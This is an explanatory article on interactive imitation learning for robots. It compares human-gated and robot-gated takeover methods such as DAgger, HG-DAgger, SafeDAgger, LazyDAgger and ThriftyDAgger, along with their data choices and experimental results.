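# Robot-gated and human-gated intervention in interactive imitation learning

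## Who controls the robot while it learns

Imitation learning is a way of teaching a robot by example. A person performs a task, often by steering the robot through it, while a computer records what the robot's sensors registered and what the person did. A learning algorithm then fits a program that produces similar actions from similar sensor readings. Researchers have taught machines this way to drive cars, insert pegs, route cables and smooth fabric. The program that turns observations into actions is a policy, and the policy in training is the *learner*. The person whom it imitates, and who can take control of the robot, is the *supervisor*. (Many papers say "novice" and "expert".)

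In the simplest form of imitation learning, the supervisor's work ends before the robot moves on its own. In interactive imitation learning, the robot attempts the task, the supervisor takes control for a while, the learner trains on what the supervisor did, and the cycle repeats. Each period of supervisor control is a *takeover*, and the return of control to the learner is the *hand-back*. Either a person watches and decides when a takeover should happen, or the robot monitors itself and requests one. The timing matters because takeovers use a person's time and missing a necessary one can lead to a crash. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that fewer interventions may reduce cost, while a robot without necessary help can become unsafe or leave the task unfinished.

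### Copying recorded demonstrations

Behavior cloning is supervised learning applied to control. An engineer collects pairs of observations and supervisor actions, then trains the learner to minimize the average difference between its actions and the recorded ones. Its use in driving dates to the late 1980s with ALVINN, a small neural network that turned a camera image and range-finder readings into a steering angle.

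No learner fits its data perfectly. Suppose a policy cloned from recordings of a supervisor's driving steers slightly wrong and brings the car closer to the edge of the road than the supervisor ever drove. The recordings don't show what to do there, so the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the car drifts further from anything in the data. Researchers call this compounding error.

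*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on how much a learner's total cost can exceed its supervisor's. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the supervisor with probability ε in the states that the supervisor visits. The learner's total cost can then exceed the supervisor's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T arises because the learner has T chances to err, and the other because a single error can spoil every step that follows. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is the highest possible total cost for 100 steps, so 99% agreement with the supervisor does not guarantee any level of performance. The bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of the task's length.

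More demonstrations of the same kind do not help much. Ross and his co-authors had a human expert steer a kart around a track floating in space in the video game Super Tux Kart, and trained a program to steer from the game image. They added a lap of about 1,000 data points per round for 20 rounds, but the cloned learner kept falling off as often as before. The laps were nearly identical and contained almost nothing about recovering from a mistake. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., a planning program played the expert, and the cloned learner often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped obstacles from a good distance away, so the data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

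### DAgger and its weighted coin

The obvious remedy is to find out what the supervisor would do in the states that the *learner* reaches. Ross and his co-authors built an algorithm around this, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which works as follows:

1. The supervisor performs the task, and the algorithm trains a first learner on the recordings.
2. The robot attempts the task again with learner and supervisor sharing control. The supervisor supplies an action for every state that the robot visits, whether or not the robot executes it.
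3. The algorithm adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones and retrains the learner on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineer keeps the learner that does best on validation.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the supervisor as deciding at each state whether to agree with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done.

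In step 2, the robot chooses at random whose action to execute at each time step, taking the supervisor's with probability β (beta) and the learner's otherwise. In the first round β is normally 1, which amounts to plain demonstration. After that the designer lowers β, either gradually (multiplying it by some fraction each round) or straight to 0. The theory only requires that the average of β over all rounds shrink toward zero.

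Dropping β straight to 0 often worked best in practice. In the Mario game, halving β every round did slightly better, with an average distance per stage of 3,030 against 2,980, out of a possible 4,200 or so. This was probably because an occasional expert action freed Mario from places where he would otherwise have been stuck for the rest of the run, producing the same useless data. Learning was much slower when β fell by only 10% each round.

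The extra labeling improves the worst case from T²ε to roughly u·T·ε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best available policy on the states gathered across all rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor controls every step afterwards. When the supervisor can recover quickly from a mistake, u is small, and with u = 1 the main term in the example above falls from 100 to 1. When a mistake is irreversible, u can grow as large as T and the advantage disappears. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss function, an assumption that generally fails for deep neural networks. On the kart track, at least, the results were consistent with the theory, and the DAgger learner almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

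### Why this suits human experts badly

In DAgger with β at 0, the learner does all the driving, and the human supervisor has to keep turning the wheel as if driving, even though it has no effect on the car. People normally steer by turning a little, watching how the car responds, and adjusting. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that this version of DAgger removes that feedback. Zhang and Cho (2016) raise the same objection in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* and add that the constant work easily exhausts a human operator.

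Raising β gives the supervisor more control, but in short stretches. If control is assigned at random at each step, with probability β of going to the supervisor, the supervisor keeps it for an average of 1/(1 − β) steps at a time. At β = 0.5 that is two steps, or 0.4 seconds for a controller that acts five times a second, as the kart's did. The steering wheel works only some of the time, which feels like lag to the driver. Drivers adapt to lag by changing how they drive, often by overcorrecting, so the recorded actions become reactions to the random switching, and the learner imitates them. Kelly and colleagues add that switching can destabilize a vehicle even when each of the two controllers would be stable alone.

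There is little direct evidence for this argument. In their driving experiments, Kelly and colleagues started β at 0.85 and cut it by 15% after each of five rounds, and the DAgger learner became erratic in the later rounds. They suggest lag as a possible cause but did not test label quality separately. The kart result is some evidence against that explanation, because a human supplied the labels with β at 0 after the first lap and the learner still stopped falling. But the kart task only required steering along one axis at a fixed speed, and such steering is probably among the easiest things to label.

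The objection also does not apply when the expert is software. Zhang and Cho tested their method, SafeDAgger, with a rule-based controller as the expert. Such a controller needs no feel for the car and never tires, so good results with it do not show how well a person would have done.

### The gate

Flipping a coin to decide whether the expert or the learner acts ignores the current situation. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) notes that this lets through even a highly unsafe action from the learner with probability 1 − β. Later methods choose who acts based on the situation.

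The general name for this device is a *gate*: the rule or person that decides, at each moment, whether the learner or the supervisor controls the robot. Mathematically it is a function g that outputs 1 when the supervisor has control and 0 when the learner does. Write x for the full state of the world, o for the part of it that the learner observes, S for the supervisor's policy and L for the learner's. The combined policy that drives the robot is

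**executed action = g(x) · S(x) + (1 − g(x)) · L(o)**

g is always 0 or 1, so one of the two terms is zero at every step and the robot never blends the two actions. The same formula covers DAgger's coin flip, which is a gate that outputs 1 with probability β regardless of x.

Gates that fit the same formula can differ in the information they use. Kelly and colleagues deliberately write x for the human and o for the learner, because a person in the car has many sources of information that the learner lacks. A human gate can use all of them to decide who has control. A gate that runs on the robot usually has only the learner's observations and outputs to work from, so it can miss the same things the learner misses.

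### Starting a takeover, ending it, and keeping the data

A designer who gives up the coin has to assign several decisions that the single word "gate" runs together.

The two main families of design are named for who starts a takeover. In a *human-gated* design, the supervisor watches the robot and decides when to take control. In a *robot-gated* design, the robot decides when to send a *takeover request*. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction and stresses that human gating requires continuous monitoring, which becomes impractical when a few people must look after many robots. Some designs let either side start a takeover. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009), which predates DAgger, describes one in which the robot requests demonstrations when its confidence is low and the teacher can also correct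 its mistakes.

A robot-gated system has more information when deciding whether to end a takeover than when deciding whether to start one. While the learner is driving, the system has no supervisor action to compare with the learner's, so it has to predict trouble. Once the supervisor takes control, both actions are available at every step and the system can measure the gap between them. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (AIM), accordingly define one function for switching to the human and another for staying with the human, and only the second takes the supervisor's action as an input. If the supervisor decides when to end the takeover instead, they have to guess how the robot will behave afterwards, as Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) note in *LazyDAgger*.

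The methods also differ in which data they train on. DAgger and EnsembleDAgger keep a supervisor action for every state visited. SafeDAgger keeps only the states that its safety rule flagged as unsafe for the learner, which reduces the number of labels and concentrates them on difficult situations. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) keeps only what the supervisor did during takeovers. ThriftyDAgger also trains the learner on takeover data, but it saves data from when the learner is in control as well and uses it to estimate the risk of failure.

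If a supervisor was watching and did not intervene, that is some evidence that the learner was doing acceptably. If nobody was watching, the lack of a request from the robot shows only that its rule for requesting help was not triggered. A designer who wants to reuse data from periods without intervention as examples of good behavior therefore has a much better case under human gating.

The table gives the first two assignments for seven methods, as each method's paper describes them. "Gap" means the difference between the learner's action and the supervisor's.

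| Method | Year | Who starts a takeover | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-Based Autonomy | 2009 | Robot, when its confidence is low; the teacher can also correct mistakes | Robot, for demonstrations it requested, once its confidence is high enough |
| SafeDAgger | 2016 | Robot, when a learned rule predicts a large gap | Robot, by the same rule |
| HG-DAgger | 2018 | Supervisor | Supervisor |
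| EnsembleDAgger | 2018 | Robot, when the gap is large or its networks disagree with one another | Robot, by the same rule |
| LazyDAgger | 2021 | Robot, when a learned rule predicts a large gap | Robot, when the measured gap falls below a stricter limit |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2021 | Robot, when the state is unfamiliar or failure looks likely | Robot, when the measured gap and the estimated risk are both low |
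| AIM | 2025 | Supervisor for the first one or two runs, then robot | Supervisor for those runs, then robot, when the measured gap is small |

Later papers class EnsembleDAgger as robot-gated, and the robot's rule does switch control. But the original rule checks the gap between the learner's and the supervisor's actions as well as the disagreement among networks, so it needs the supervisor's action even while the learner is driving. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, likewise has the expert supply an action at every time step. A person supervising this way could never look away. When Cai and colleagues compare EnsembleDAgger with AIM, they describe a version that asks for help on disagreement alone, which could leave the supervisor free between requests. Readers of a result for "EnsembleDAgger" should therefore check which version the experimenters ran.

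In nearly every row, the same party starts and ends the takeover, though the definitions don't require this. A robot could ask for help and then let the supervisor decide when to hand back control. By then the supervisor will have been controlling the robot for a while and may well see things that the learner's sensors miss. None of the seven methods assigns the decisions that way.

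## Training with a human who decides when to take over

Human-gated training pipelines in 2026 still use the loop that Kelly and colleagues designed for HG-DAgger in 2018. The loop is based on the assumption that people supply better actions when they have sole control for a while.

### The HG-DAgger loop

1. The algorithm clones a first learner from the supervisor's demonstrations, as in DAgger.
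2. The learner controls the robot while the supervisor watches.
3. When the supervisor judges that the robot has entered an unsafe region, they take control and guide it back to a safe, stable state.
4. The computer records observations and supervisor actions during the takeover, and at no other time.
5. The supervisor hands control back, and the learner continues from there.
6. After a fixed number of runs, the algorithm pools the new recordings with the old and retrains, again as in DAgger. Steps 2 to 6 repeat.

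The loop starts with behavior cloning because an untrained learner would steer the robot into states that a competent learner never visits, and corrections in those states would teach it little.

Kelly and colleagues call the states that the supervisor judges safe the *permitted set*, P. In the earlier notation, where g = 1 puts the supervisor in control, the gate is then

**g(x) = 1 if x is outside P, and 0 if x is inside P**

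and the data from round i are

**Dᵢ = all pairs (o, S(x)) from that round's runs for which g(x) = 1**

where o is again the learner's observation and S(x) the supervisor's action.

P has no formula. It exists only as the supervisor's judgment, and two supervisors may well draw it differently.

### A doubt threshold from logged takeovers

Each takeover marks a state that a person considered unsafe, and HG-DAgger uses these marks to estimate P. The learner is an ensemble, meaning several neural networks trained for the same job. Where the training data are thin, the networks tend to disagree. For a car with two outputs, steering angle and speed, the *doubt* at an observation o is

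**d(o) = √(v₁² + v₂²)**

where v₁ is the variance of the networks' steering outputs and v₂ the variance of their speed outputs. The computer logs the doubt at the start of every takeover. When training ends, the threshold τ (tau) is the average of the last quarter of that log, so with 40 takeovers it is the average of the last 10. The later takeovers are more relevant because they come from runs with a learner close to the finished one, and a whole quarter of the log still gives a reasonable number of them. The estimated permitted set contains every state in which d(o) is at most τ.

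The threshold does not affect who drives during training. Kelly and colleagues used it to examine the finished learner, and proposed that a later system switch to a more cautious controller whenever doubt exceeded it. Chernova and Veloso had earlier used a rule of thumb to set a comparable limit at three times the average distance between neighboring points in the dataset.

The learned threshold separated safe from risky states in a driving simulator. When the learner started inside the estimated permitted set, it collided 0.6 times per kilometer, compared with 7.5 when it started outside. It also left the road 0.6 times per kilometer rather than 12.1, and stayed off it for less than half as long. But the result is sensitive to τ, since a slightly higher threshold classed dangerous parts of the road as safe and a lower one ruled out safe parts.

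### The driving experiment

The task was to weave a car between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road. The obstacles stood about 30 meters apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The learner received seven numbers, which gave the car's position, heading and speed, its distance to each edge of its lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. It returned a steering angle and a speed.

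Kelly and colleagues collected 10,000 labels (observations paired with the supervisor's actions) and trained one learner on them by behavioral cloning. They then refined that learner separately with more cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger, each over five further rounds of 2,000 labels. The only round with fewer labels was HG-DAgger's last, because by then the learner was avoiding unsafe states without help.

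In simulation, every learner was tested on the same eight obstacle layouts. HG-DAgger's collision and road departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of the other two methods.

They also trained and tested on a real car. The road and obstacles existed only in simulation, a safety driver monitored the car throughout, and the supervisor steered with a second wheel and set of pedals. The table gives the results over five obstacle layouts. The last column measures how much the learner's distribution of steering angles differed from a human driver's, so lower is closer to human.

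| Training method | Collisions | Road departures | Distance from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.1173 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.1057 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.0834 |

The published rates imply that the cloned learner and the DAgger learner each drove about one kilometer. HG-DAgger's lead over DAgger on the road is therefore one collision and one departure, and Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little data for statistical significance. The comparison also uses equal numbers of labels and doesn't count the time the supervisor spent watching. I would put more weight on the simulation results, but they come from a single task with seven clean inputs.

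Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that HG-DAgger does not suit domains where the expert cannot quickly spot and react to danger, because it relies on the expert for safety during training.

### When people actually step in

The gate equation describes a supervisor who reacts to the current state, which does not fit data from real takeovers well. *Q-OIL* (2026) compares moments when people took control with moments when they did not. The learner's chosen action was about equally good, relative to the best available action, in both groups, but takeovers tended to come after the robot's progress had plateaued or declined over the preceding steps. People seem to let a single poor action pass and step in when the robot has stalled.

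Whether a person accepts a state then depends on how the robot got there, so their permitted set is not strictly a set of states. This also affects how far to trust published results, because experimenters often replace the supervisor with a program that takes over whenever the current action is bad enough, and such a program steps in at different moments from a person.

Experience also affects when people take over. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised robots in four scenarios, each with a predefined point of failure. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who waited until nearer the failure point, and novices' timing varied less. Novices reported relying on simple cues, such as the robot stalling, coming close to an obstacle or returning to an area it had already covered. The scenario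 accounted for more of the variation in timing than expertise did.

These findings make the instructions to supervisors part of the design, and published methods word them quite differently. HG-DAgger's supervisor steps in when the state is unsafe. In *DeMaVLA*, a system for folding laundry (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the operator also steps in when the state is unstable or clearly suboptimal, which is a much lower threshold. Early takeovers protect the robot but hide whether the learner would have recovered by itself, while late ones risk damage and can degrade the learner's final policy. Since the novices' cues were associated with more consistent timing, a list of visible cues may work better as an instruction than "step in when it looks unsafe", although the study did not test instructions.

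Liao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DexPIE*, removed some of the guesswork about when to take over. When a run failed, they restored the scene to the same stage of the task, let the robot try again, and stepped in before the point where it had failed. Restoring the scene is practical for a bottle on a table but harder for a car in traffic.

### The takeover device

In Kelly and colleagues' car, the supervisor took control by turning the steering wheel and handed it back by pressing a button. A wheel is close to ideal for this because drivers already know how to use it and it controls only a few quantities.

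A robot arm needs more control inputs because its gripper moves along three axes and rotates around three more. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) let people take over from home with a smartphone. The user watched the robot on a video stream and held down a button to take control. The gripper then copied the phone's movements, starting from its own current position. Another button paused the robot. The researchers ran the system only in simulation because pandemic restrictions kept them from their robot arms.

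Robots with human-like hands pose a further problem. People usually control these hands with sensor gloves, and software translates the pose of the person's fingers into a pose for the robot's. If a supervisor takes over with relaxed, open fingers while the robot is gripping a drill, the robot's hand opens and drops the drill. Li, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) call this a gesture jump in *Hand-in-the-Loop*. They used two robot arms, each with a 21-joint hand, and operators triggered takeovers with foot pedals because the gloves kept their hands busy.

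Their remedy is to copy changes in the person's pose instead of the pose itself. At takeover, the software records the poses of the person's hand and the robot's hand, then passes on only how far the person's fingers have moved since. If the person keeps still, the robot's grip doesn't change. Li and colleagues tested this by having operators switch control back and forth while the robot held an object. In the test with a bread clip, the mean jump in the hand's joint commands was 99.8% smaller than with a direct switch to glove control. Direct switching often made the robot drop its tool or let go of the drill's trigger, but with the relative method the robot kept its hold in nearly every trial.

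The relative mapping reduced precision somewhat. Operators using it picked up a drill and pressed its trigger in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 10 of 10 with ordinary glove control. When picking up small parts, they had one failed grasp over ten trials, compared with eight with ordinary glove control.

Another approach is to match the poses before switching. In DexPIE, the operator lines up their wrist and fingers with the robot's and then presses a key, and the software smooths the remaining difference. *ROVE* (2026), by researchers at XPENG Robotics and several universities, uses two people to take over a humanoid robot. One person watches and pauses the robot when a failure looks likely. After the second person, wearing motion-capture equipment and a VR headset, has copied the robot's posture as closely as possible, the first person switches control to them. The software smooths the first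 commands, and the researchers cut the pause from the recording. These steps take too long for taking over a car at speed.

Even with these precautions, skilled operators in the ROVE project began their takeovers badly. They hesitated, pulled the robot's hand back, or spent time getting used to its posture. The researchers called this the adaptation stage. When they ran HG-DAgger on the data and treated every takeover action as a good example, the resulting policy did worse on both tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated too.

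HG-DAgger's central assumption is that uninterrupted human control yields good labels. This held up well enough for driving with a steering wheel, but for a humanoid it seems to hold only after the first part of the takeover.

### Handing control back

The supervisor must also decide how long to keep control. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor returns control once the robot is in a safe region. Manipulation tasks such as inserting a pod into a coffee machine have bottlenecks, short stretches that only a precise sequence of actions gets through. Mandlekar and colleagues expect that people will usually take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and return control once it is through, so the start and end of a takeover mark the hard part.

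Once operators in the ROVE project took over, they kept control until the task was finished. This yields complete examples of recovery, but it does not show whether the learner could have continued from the state the operator restored.

Switching control back to the learner can also cause a jolt. Many current policies predict a block of future actions at once, and a new block may not continue the supervisor's motion. *Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses a learner that predicts 50 actions, or one second of motion, at a time. When the supervisor hands back control, the software fixes the supervisor's last few actions as the start of the learner's next block, and the learner predicts the rest from there.

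Li and colleagues tried to make both switches less abrupt by never giving the operator full control. In what they call copilot mode, the learner keeps driving the arms while the operator's wrist movements add small corrections to its commands. The executed action is a blend of the two, so the gate is no longer either 0 or 1. Policies trained on copilot data generally did better than those trained on full takeovers, which Li and colleagues attribute to the data staying closer to what the learner does by itself. However, they scored each policy on only 10 runs, so the ranking is tentative.

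### What to train on

Mandlekar and colleagues object to HG-DAgger's practice of training only on takeovers, because it can greatly change the learner's behavior from one round to the next. The retrained learner then makes mistakes in new places, and the corrections already collected may no longer apply.

Their alternative, Intervention Weighted Regression, keeps all the samples but stores takeover and non-takeover samples in separate datasets. It draws equal numbers from each for every training batch and applies ordinary behavior cloning. If the supervisor had control 10% of the time, each takeover sample counts nine times as much as each non-takeover sample. The takeover samples teach the learner to get through the bottleneck, and the rest keep it close to its previous behavior, so it still reaches the states where the supervisor made corrections.

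They derive this by treating the supervisor as someone who edits the training data. Let q be the distribution of runs in the edited dataset, p the distribution that the learner would produce alone, and R the total reward of a run. The supervisor then chooses q to maximize

**E_q[log R] − KL(q ‖ p)**

The first term is the average log reward of the runs in the dataset. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the edited runs move away from what the learner does by itself. The supervisor wants successful runs with as little interference as possible. The learner then imitates q by ordinary cloning with weighted samples, and the two steps alternate. Methods differ in what they assume about q. HG-DAgger, for example, in effect gives zero weight to everything outside takeovers.

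Mandlekar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, threading and using a coffee machine. It did better than other ways of learning from takeovers, and better than training on an equal number of samples from full demonstrations. The results held for data from several operators.

Reweighting still treats the learner's own actions as examples to copy, including the ones that led to a takeover, which Expert Intervention Learning treats as evidence of a mistake. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, and *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) described it more fully. The method assumes that the supervisor considers some combinations of state and action good enough, does not intervene while the robot keeps to them, and takes over as soon as it leaves them.

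Under that model, the timing of takeovers sorts the data into categories:

- Most of the stretch before a takeover is good enough, because the supervisor let it happen.
- The last part of that stretch is bad. The opening moments of the takeover can count as bad too, since the robot is still in a poor state.
- Every supervisor action during the takeover is an example to imitate.

Suppose the learner drove for 10 seconds before a takeover, and the designer chose to mark the last fifth of that time as bad. The first 8 seconds then count as good enough and the last 2 as bad.

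The learner does not copy actions directly. It learns a cost function Q(s, a), which scores action a in state s, and always picks the action with the lowest cost. Each category becomes a constraint on Q:

- good enough: **Q(s, a) ≤ B**
- bad: **Q(s, a) > B**
- supervisor's action a against any other action a′: **Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′)**

B is a fixed cutoff, which Spencer and colleagues set to 0. During training, a good-enough sample that scores above the cutoff, or a bad sample that scores below it, incurs a penalty equal to its distance from the cutoff. A constant λ sets how much imitating the supervisor counts relative to staying in the good-enough region. The learner only needs to drive well enough that the supervisor has no reason to step in, so it may drive quite differently from the supervisor.

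In simulated and real driving tests, the learner was able to avoid collisions after training on a few hundred samples, or about one minute of supervisor control. That figure excludes the time the supervisor spent watching, which supplies much of the training signal in this method. Mandlekar and colleagues note that the 2020 version handles only discrete actions, which suits a small set of steering choices better than a robot arm.

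One method imitates the seconds just before a takeover at low weight, while the other, from Spencer and colleagues, marks them as wrong. The second approach seems right when supervisors react promptly, because the error then falls inside the marked window. If people wait for progress to stall, as the *Q-OIL* data suggest, the error may come well before that window, and the method would treat the action that caused the trouble as acceptable. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) extends Expert Intervention Learning to this case.

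A lack of intervention is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Several later methods use it only by assigning hand-picked weights to the learner's own samples. *MILE* (2025) explicitly models the supervisor, including why they choose not to step in.

### Human gating for robot foundation models

Recent pipelines apply the same loop to much larger models. Many of these are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Engineers train such a model on a large amount of robot data, fine-tune it for a task, and then use takeovers to correct the remaining failures.

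DeMaVLA, from the appliance maker Midea, follows HG-DAgger almost exactly. Su and colleagues first trained the 6.6-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 hours of two-armed demonstrations. An operator then watched it fold laundry, took full control at failures and released it afterwards, and only the takeover segments were added to the training set. They worked through shirts, skirts, pants and towels in that order, and the later items needed less additional data. They suggest using the takeover rate to decide when to stop collecting data, since it falls as the policy improves. The rate could also fall because the supervisor is tired, so a designer would want an independent test of success as well.

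The finished model completed 92.5% of 80 folding trials, against 76.3% for π0, an existing vision-language-action model fine-tuned on the same four tasks. The two models differed in architecture and pretraining as well as in the use of takeovers, and no test isolates the effect of the takeovers. Pretraining clearly contributed a lot, since success with the same shirt-folding data for fine-tuning rose from 55% after 500 hours of pretraining to 100% after 5,000.

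Li and colleagues isolated the effect of takeovers more cleanly. They started from a model fine-tuned on 20 hours of demonstrations and added either one hour of new demonstrations or one hour of corrected runs, with the same training schedule. The policies trained on corrected runs did 19% better on average across three tasks. Adding demonstrations brought only small and inconsistent gains, much as extra laps did for the cloned kart driver.

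DexPIE keeps the human gate but also learns from failures. Liao and colleagues collected 157 runs, totaling 55.4 minutes, on three tasks with a robot arm and hand. Supervisors stepped in during 59 of the runs, and 39 ended in failure. A second network, the critic, used these runs to estimate how much each action helped or hurt. The learner then trained on all the runs, with that estimate as an extra input. One round raised the average success rate by 37.3 percentage points over the cloned policy, and the method also beat HG-DAgger.

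In that comparison, "HG-DAgger" meant training on successful runs only. In the ROVE project it meant treating all takeover actions as good examples, and in the original method it means training on takeover segments alone. Readers therefore need to check what the baseline was trained on when a paper claims to beat HG-DAgger.

Liu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, tested that choice directly in Pixel-UMI. They trained their first policy only on recordings of people doing the tasks with handheld, sensor-equipped grippers. These recordings capture motion but not force, and the robot did very poorly at folding a box and hanging up a jacket. Operators then corrected it over two rounds, each adding 60 successful corrected runs per task. After each round, the researchers trained two new policies from scratch, one on the complete runs and one on the takeover segments alone, and included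 the original human demonstrations in both. The table gives average progress over the two tasks, where 100% means every trial finished.

| Training data added to the human demonstrations | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete corrected runs | 6.82% | 50.68% | 79.77% |
| Takeover segments only | 6.82% | 47.27% | 69.77% |

The complete runs did better, and their lead grew from about 3 points to 10. This is consistent with Mandlekar and colleagues' argument for keeping the learner's own actions, although Liu and colleagues sampled all the data uniformly, without reweighting. The learner's actions also came only from successful runs, which excluded many of the worst ones before training.

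The experiment's design may also explain part of the lead. Both versions trained on the same runs, and a single policy produced the second round. At least one version was therefore learning from corrections to mistakes it had not made, which interactive imitation learning is meant to avoid. With 20 trials per task, the 10-point lead is suggestive at most.

Training on takeover segments alone still raised the robot's success rate from 7% to 70% in Pixel-UMI, whereas in ROVE it made the policy worse than using no takeovers. The robots and tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, and the takeovers also differed. Pixel-UMI's operators nudged the gripper from wherever it already was, while ROVE's first had to match their whole body to a humanoid's posture. Discarding the segments where the learner was in control may be tolerable when takeovers are smooth, but a poor choice when they begin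 with several seconds of fumbling.

Liu and colleagues also trained on the corrected robot runs alone, without the human demonstrations, and got 73.41%. They still kept the demonstrations in the pipeline because operators often struggle to produce successful runs of these tasks without a first policy to correct.

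## Training with a robot that decides when to ask

During a takeover, a robot gate can measure the gap between the learner's action and the supervisor's. LazyDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and AIM all use this gap to decide when to return control to the learner. Before a takeover, the gate can only predict whether the learner needs help, and the three methods differ much more in how they make that prediction.

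Robot gating also requires the robot to wait for its supervisor, and Hoque and colleagues assume in LazyDAgger that it can pause its task until the supervisor has control. An arm above a table can usually do that, but a car in traffic cannot. Zhang and Cho trained one version of SafeDAgger to predict the gap one second ahead, which would give a driver a little warning. Its results followed a similar trend to the standard version's.

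### Predicted gaps and disagreeing networks

In SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho train a small classifier, which they call the safety policy, on states where they already know the expert's action. The classifier uses image features from the learner's own network to predict directly whether the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's steering angles exceeds a threshold τ. It does not consider braking. They set τ to 0.0025, so on a steering scale from −1 to 1, the learner could be off by 0.05 before a state counted as unsafe. About a fifth of the initial training examples were unsafe by this measure.

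The learner drives when the classifier predicts a small gap, and the expert drives otherwise. After each round, Zhang and Cho retrain the classifier along with the learner, because the states that are difficult for the learner have changed. They argue that classifying is easier than driving, since the classifier may only need to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one. When they sorted camera frames by the classifier's output, the frames classified as unsafe seemed to show other cars or the start of a sharp curve.

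The same classifier also decides when the expert should stop driving. If its prediction drops too early, control goes back to the learner after a step or two and may soon return to the expert, which a person would experience as repeated interruptions.

A single limit on the gap is also a crude measure of danger. A robot gripper can safely move through empty space quite differently from how the supervisor would move it, but a much smaller difference can ruin a grasp. Menda and colleagues similarly argue, using the example of driving near a wall, that any fixed limit will be too strict far from danger or too loose close to it.

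EnsembleDAgger therefore also tests whether a state is familiar, using the ensemble doubt metric that HG-DAgger later borrowed. Menda and colleagues reason that a competent expert avoids danger, so the demonstrations contain few states near a failure, and an unfamiliar state is more likely to be near one.

In an experiment on a simulated pendulum, both tests were set to let the learner act in the same share of possible states. The doubt test permitted states close to the training data. The gap test permitted scattered regions, some of them dangerous, where the learner and the expert happened to agree.

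The version that requests help based on uncertainty alone can leave the supervisor free between requests, but it treats familiar states as safe. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks have bottlenecks where the expert must regularly pass close to failure. An ensemble trained on many such passes will tend to agree there, so its uncertainty stays low even when the margin for error is small.

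LazyDAgger keeps SafeDAgger's classifier for requests but stops using it once the supervisor has control. It then hands back control only when the measured gap falls below a lower limit than the one for asking. When Hoque and colleagues later ran LazyDAgger on a simulated peg task, they set the limit for asking at 0.015 and the limit for hand-back at 0.00375. A gap of 0.01 would therefore neither trigger a request nor end a takeover. Control engineers call the range between the limits a hysteresis band, and household thermostats use one to stop the heating from switching on and off every few seconds. The supervisor takes over less often, but for longer each time.

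LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions before the robot executes them, but records the clean action as the label. The robot therefore visits a wider range of states near those where it needed help, and the learner gets a correct action for each. In the simulated walking and running tasks, the supervisor was a program, so the noise could not disrupt its feel for the controls. A person would notice the robot departing slightly from every command, which is close to the problem that HG-DAgger's uninterrupted control was meant to solve. ThriftyDAgger keeps the hysteresis band and drops the noise.

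### ThriftyDAgger's two scores

ThriftyDAgger requests a takeover in unfamiliar states and in familiar states where the learner is likely to fail, and it uses a separate score for each.

*Novelty* is the disagreement score again. Hoque and colleagues train five networks on different random resamples of the supervisor's data. In each state, they compute the variance of each action component across the five networks and average these variances. If an action has two components, with variances of 0.04 and 0.10, the novelty is 0.07.

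*Risk* estimates how likely the learner is to fail from the current state, and it is the method's main addition. A further network learns a function Q(s, a), the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action a in state s and the learner controls it from then on. The risk is then

**Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)**

where s is the state and a the action.

The network trains on recorded steps. If s is a goal state, the target for Q is 1. Otherwise, the target is γ times the network's own estimate for the next state, with the learner choosing the action there. Value therefore spreads backwards from the goal through the states that lead to it.

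The discount γ was 0.9999, so it had little effect on short tasks. A state from which the learner always succeeds 100 steps later has a Q of about 0.99 and a risk of about 0.01. A state from which it never succeeds has a risk of 1.

On the simulated peg task, in which an arm must place a ring over a cylinder, the risk score flagged moments when the ring was wedged against the cylinder's side. On a physical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, it flagged moments when the cable was near all four. The supervisor's demonstrations pass through both places, so the learner may already be familiar with them.

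The score has two practical drawbacks. The designer needs an automatic test for whether the robot has reached the goal. The risk network also has to learn from the learner's own attempts, including its failures, so Hoque and colleagues ran 10 extra test runs after every 2,000 steps on the peg task, with no takeovers. Failures do no damage in a simulator, but on a robot that could break something, somebody would have to stand by during those runs, and during that time the design would lose its main advantage over human gating.

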